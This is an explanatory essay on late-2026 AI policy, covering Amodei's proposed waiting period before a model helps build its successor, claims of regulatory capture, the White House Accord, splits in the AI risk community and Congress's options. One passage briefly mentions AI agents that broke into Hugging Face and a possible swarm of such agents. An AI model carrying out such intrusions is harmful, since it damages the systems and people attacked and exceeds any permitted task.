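The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If each model took 90 days to help produce its successor, there would be about four generations a year without a wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait, 2.4 with a 60-day wait, and two with a 90-day wait. Anthropic's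 rule would therefore slow the cycle by about an eighth, and the proposed law by up to half. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so companies can't do it without an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. It would resume only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as it safely could. Amodei and Lifland agree about the danger and much of the remedy, but disagree about how long alignment will take.

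### Is it regulatory capture?

Some readers saw the whole campaign as a way to protect Anthropic's position. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to go public.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who has long criticised American drug regulators for excessive caution, objected to the capture explanation. The details of the proposed law give his side some support. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want protection from lawsuits and preemption of stricter state laws, but Amodei asked for neither. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should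 be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. A leader that slows down alone also loses more than its rivals, who get time to catch up.

Capture explains the second step better. If the leading companies all agree to improve their products more slowly, each saves money on training and the leader keeps its lead. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, so investors don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

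The danger may be real, and a slower pace may also benefit Anthropic, as with Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. Who sets the pace matters because a limit that a public agency sets and enforces would be harder to turn into a cartel than one the companies negotiate among themselves.

### From "hoax" to the Accord

Trump's first response was hostile. On 13 September he told reporters at his golf course in Ireland that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that "won't happen", but added that "we could put guardrails". The next day, the Associated Press reported, he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". A TechRadar headline quoted Vice President Vance as saying that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

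The government had been more active than this suggested. According to Parekh, it had pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's. In early August it had set up a voluntary security review of advanced models before release.

On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, not just systems that surpass people. In an executive order the same day, Trump told agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

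The Accord commits companies to more oversight, but it is voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. None of these deadlines limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that misses one breaks no law. California and New York, by contrast, can fine a large developer that breaks their laws, and Illinois will make yearly outside audits compulsory.

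Trump's tone changed more than his policy. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave America far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Public opinion is one likely reason he softened. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Trump also faced an election, and the heads of the largest labs had just made it harder to dismiss the danger as an invention of the industry's enemies. An accord gave him something to show worried voters without requiring anything that accelerationists had reason to fear.

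### Which alliances broke

The alliance between the large labs and the accelerationists weakened most. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, its president had helped fund Leading the Future, and Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump. But in September Altman and Musk sided with Amodei, while Sacks and Huang did not. The break was only partial, because nearly everyone, including Nvidia, could sign a voluntary accord. Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic continued.

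The AI risk community split again over whether its members should work at the labs. Some had taken up a strategy called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), under which employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit and warn the public, much as Coxon did. Scott Alexander opposed it. He wanted to keep open what he called "plan C", in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, use the lead to make their most powerful models safe, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up.

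Vitalik Buterin, who has counted Alexander among his heroes since he was a teenager, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that plan C was functionally the same as the openly domineering plans of American nationalists in the technology industry. Both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and must therefore build dangerous AI first. He thought the Bay Area's AI thinkers had moved from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones. Alexander could answer that quitting leaves the work to people who worry less. Coxon's resignation doesn't refute that, but it did more to make pacing a public issue than years of quiet persuasion inside the labs.

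The populist coalition held because Sanders and Bannon had never trusted the companies. AI ethicists also remained suspicious of the labs. Khlaaf's doubts about company-approved evaluators are close to Gebru's old complaint that AI companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Many safety advocates now share Khlaaf's doubts, so they and the ethicists could agree on government-appointed supervisors even while they disagree about extinction.

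### The "missing quadrant"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan tried to describe a position outside both camps. They reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence must follow, partly because of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

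They want governments to reform institutions now, and they say the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This position suits people who distrust both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, and much of it is useful whichever of them is right, since hospitals, for example, need to be able to survive cyberattacks either way.

The argument that organisations change slowly is strongest for AI's benefits and its effect on jobs, because a hospital or a court has to change how it works before it gains much from a new model. It is weaker for attacks, because a criminal gang has no procurement rules and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need any institution to adopt them. If Amodei is right about what a swarm of such agents could do within a year, resilience would have to improve much faster than Kapoor, Bommasani and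 Narayanan expect organisations to change. They could reply that this is a reason to start building resilience at once, and that slowing the labs does nothing about the models criminals already have.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Their committees can then hold hearings and demand documents and testimony without Trump's agreement, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do so. Huang was already due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). Democrats can also refuse to pass preemption, which leaves the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force unless a court strikes them down.

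Passing a new law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 votes in the House and 67 of the 100 in the Senate, so a bill would need many Republican votes. The pause and ban that Sanders wants therefore have little chance. A law that made the Accord's auditors compulsory would have a better chance, since the companies have already agreed to hire them and some Republicans want to write the Accord into law. Congress could also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto.

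Congress can allow AI companies to coordinate on safety despite competition law, and it can tighten controls on chip exports, as three bills that Amodei supports would do. But only the president can negotiate with Xi Jinping, and a treaty would then need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. So Amodei's third step and the international deal that Lifland considers essential still depend on Trump.
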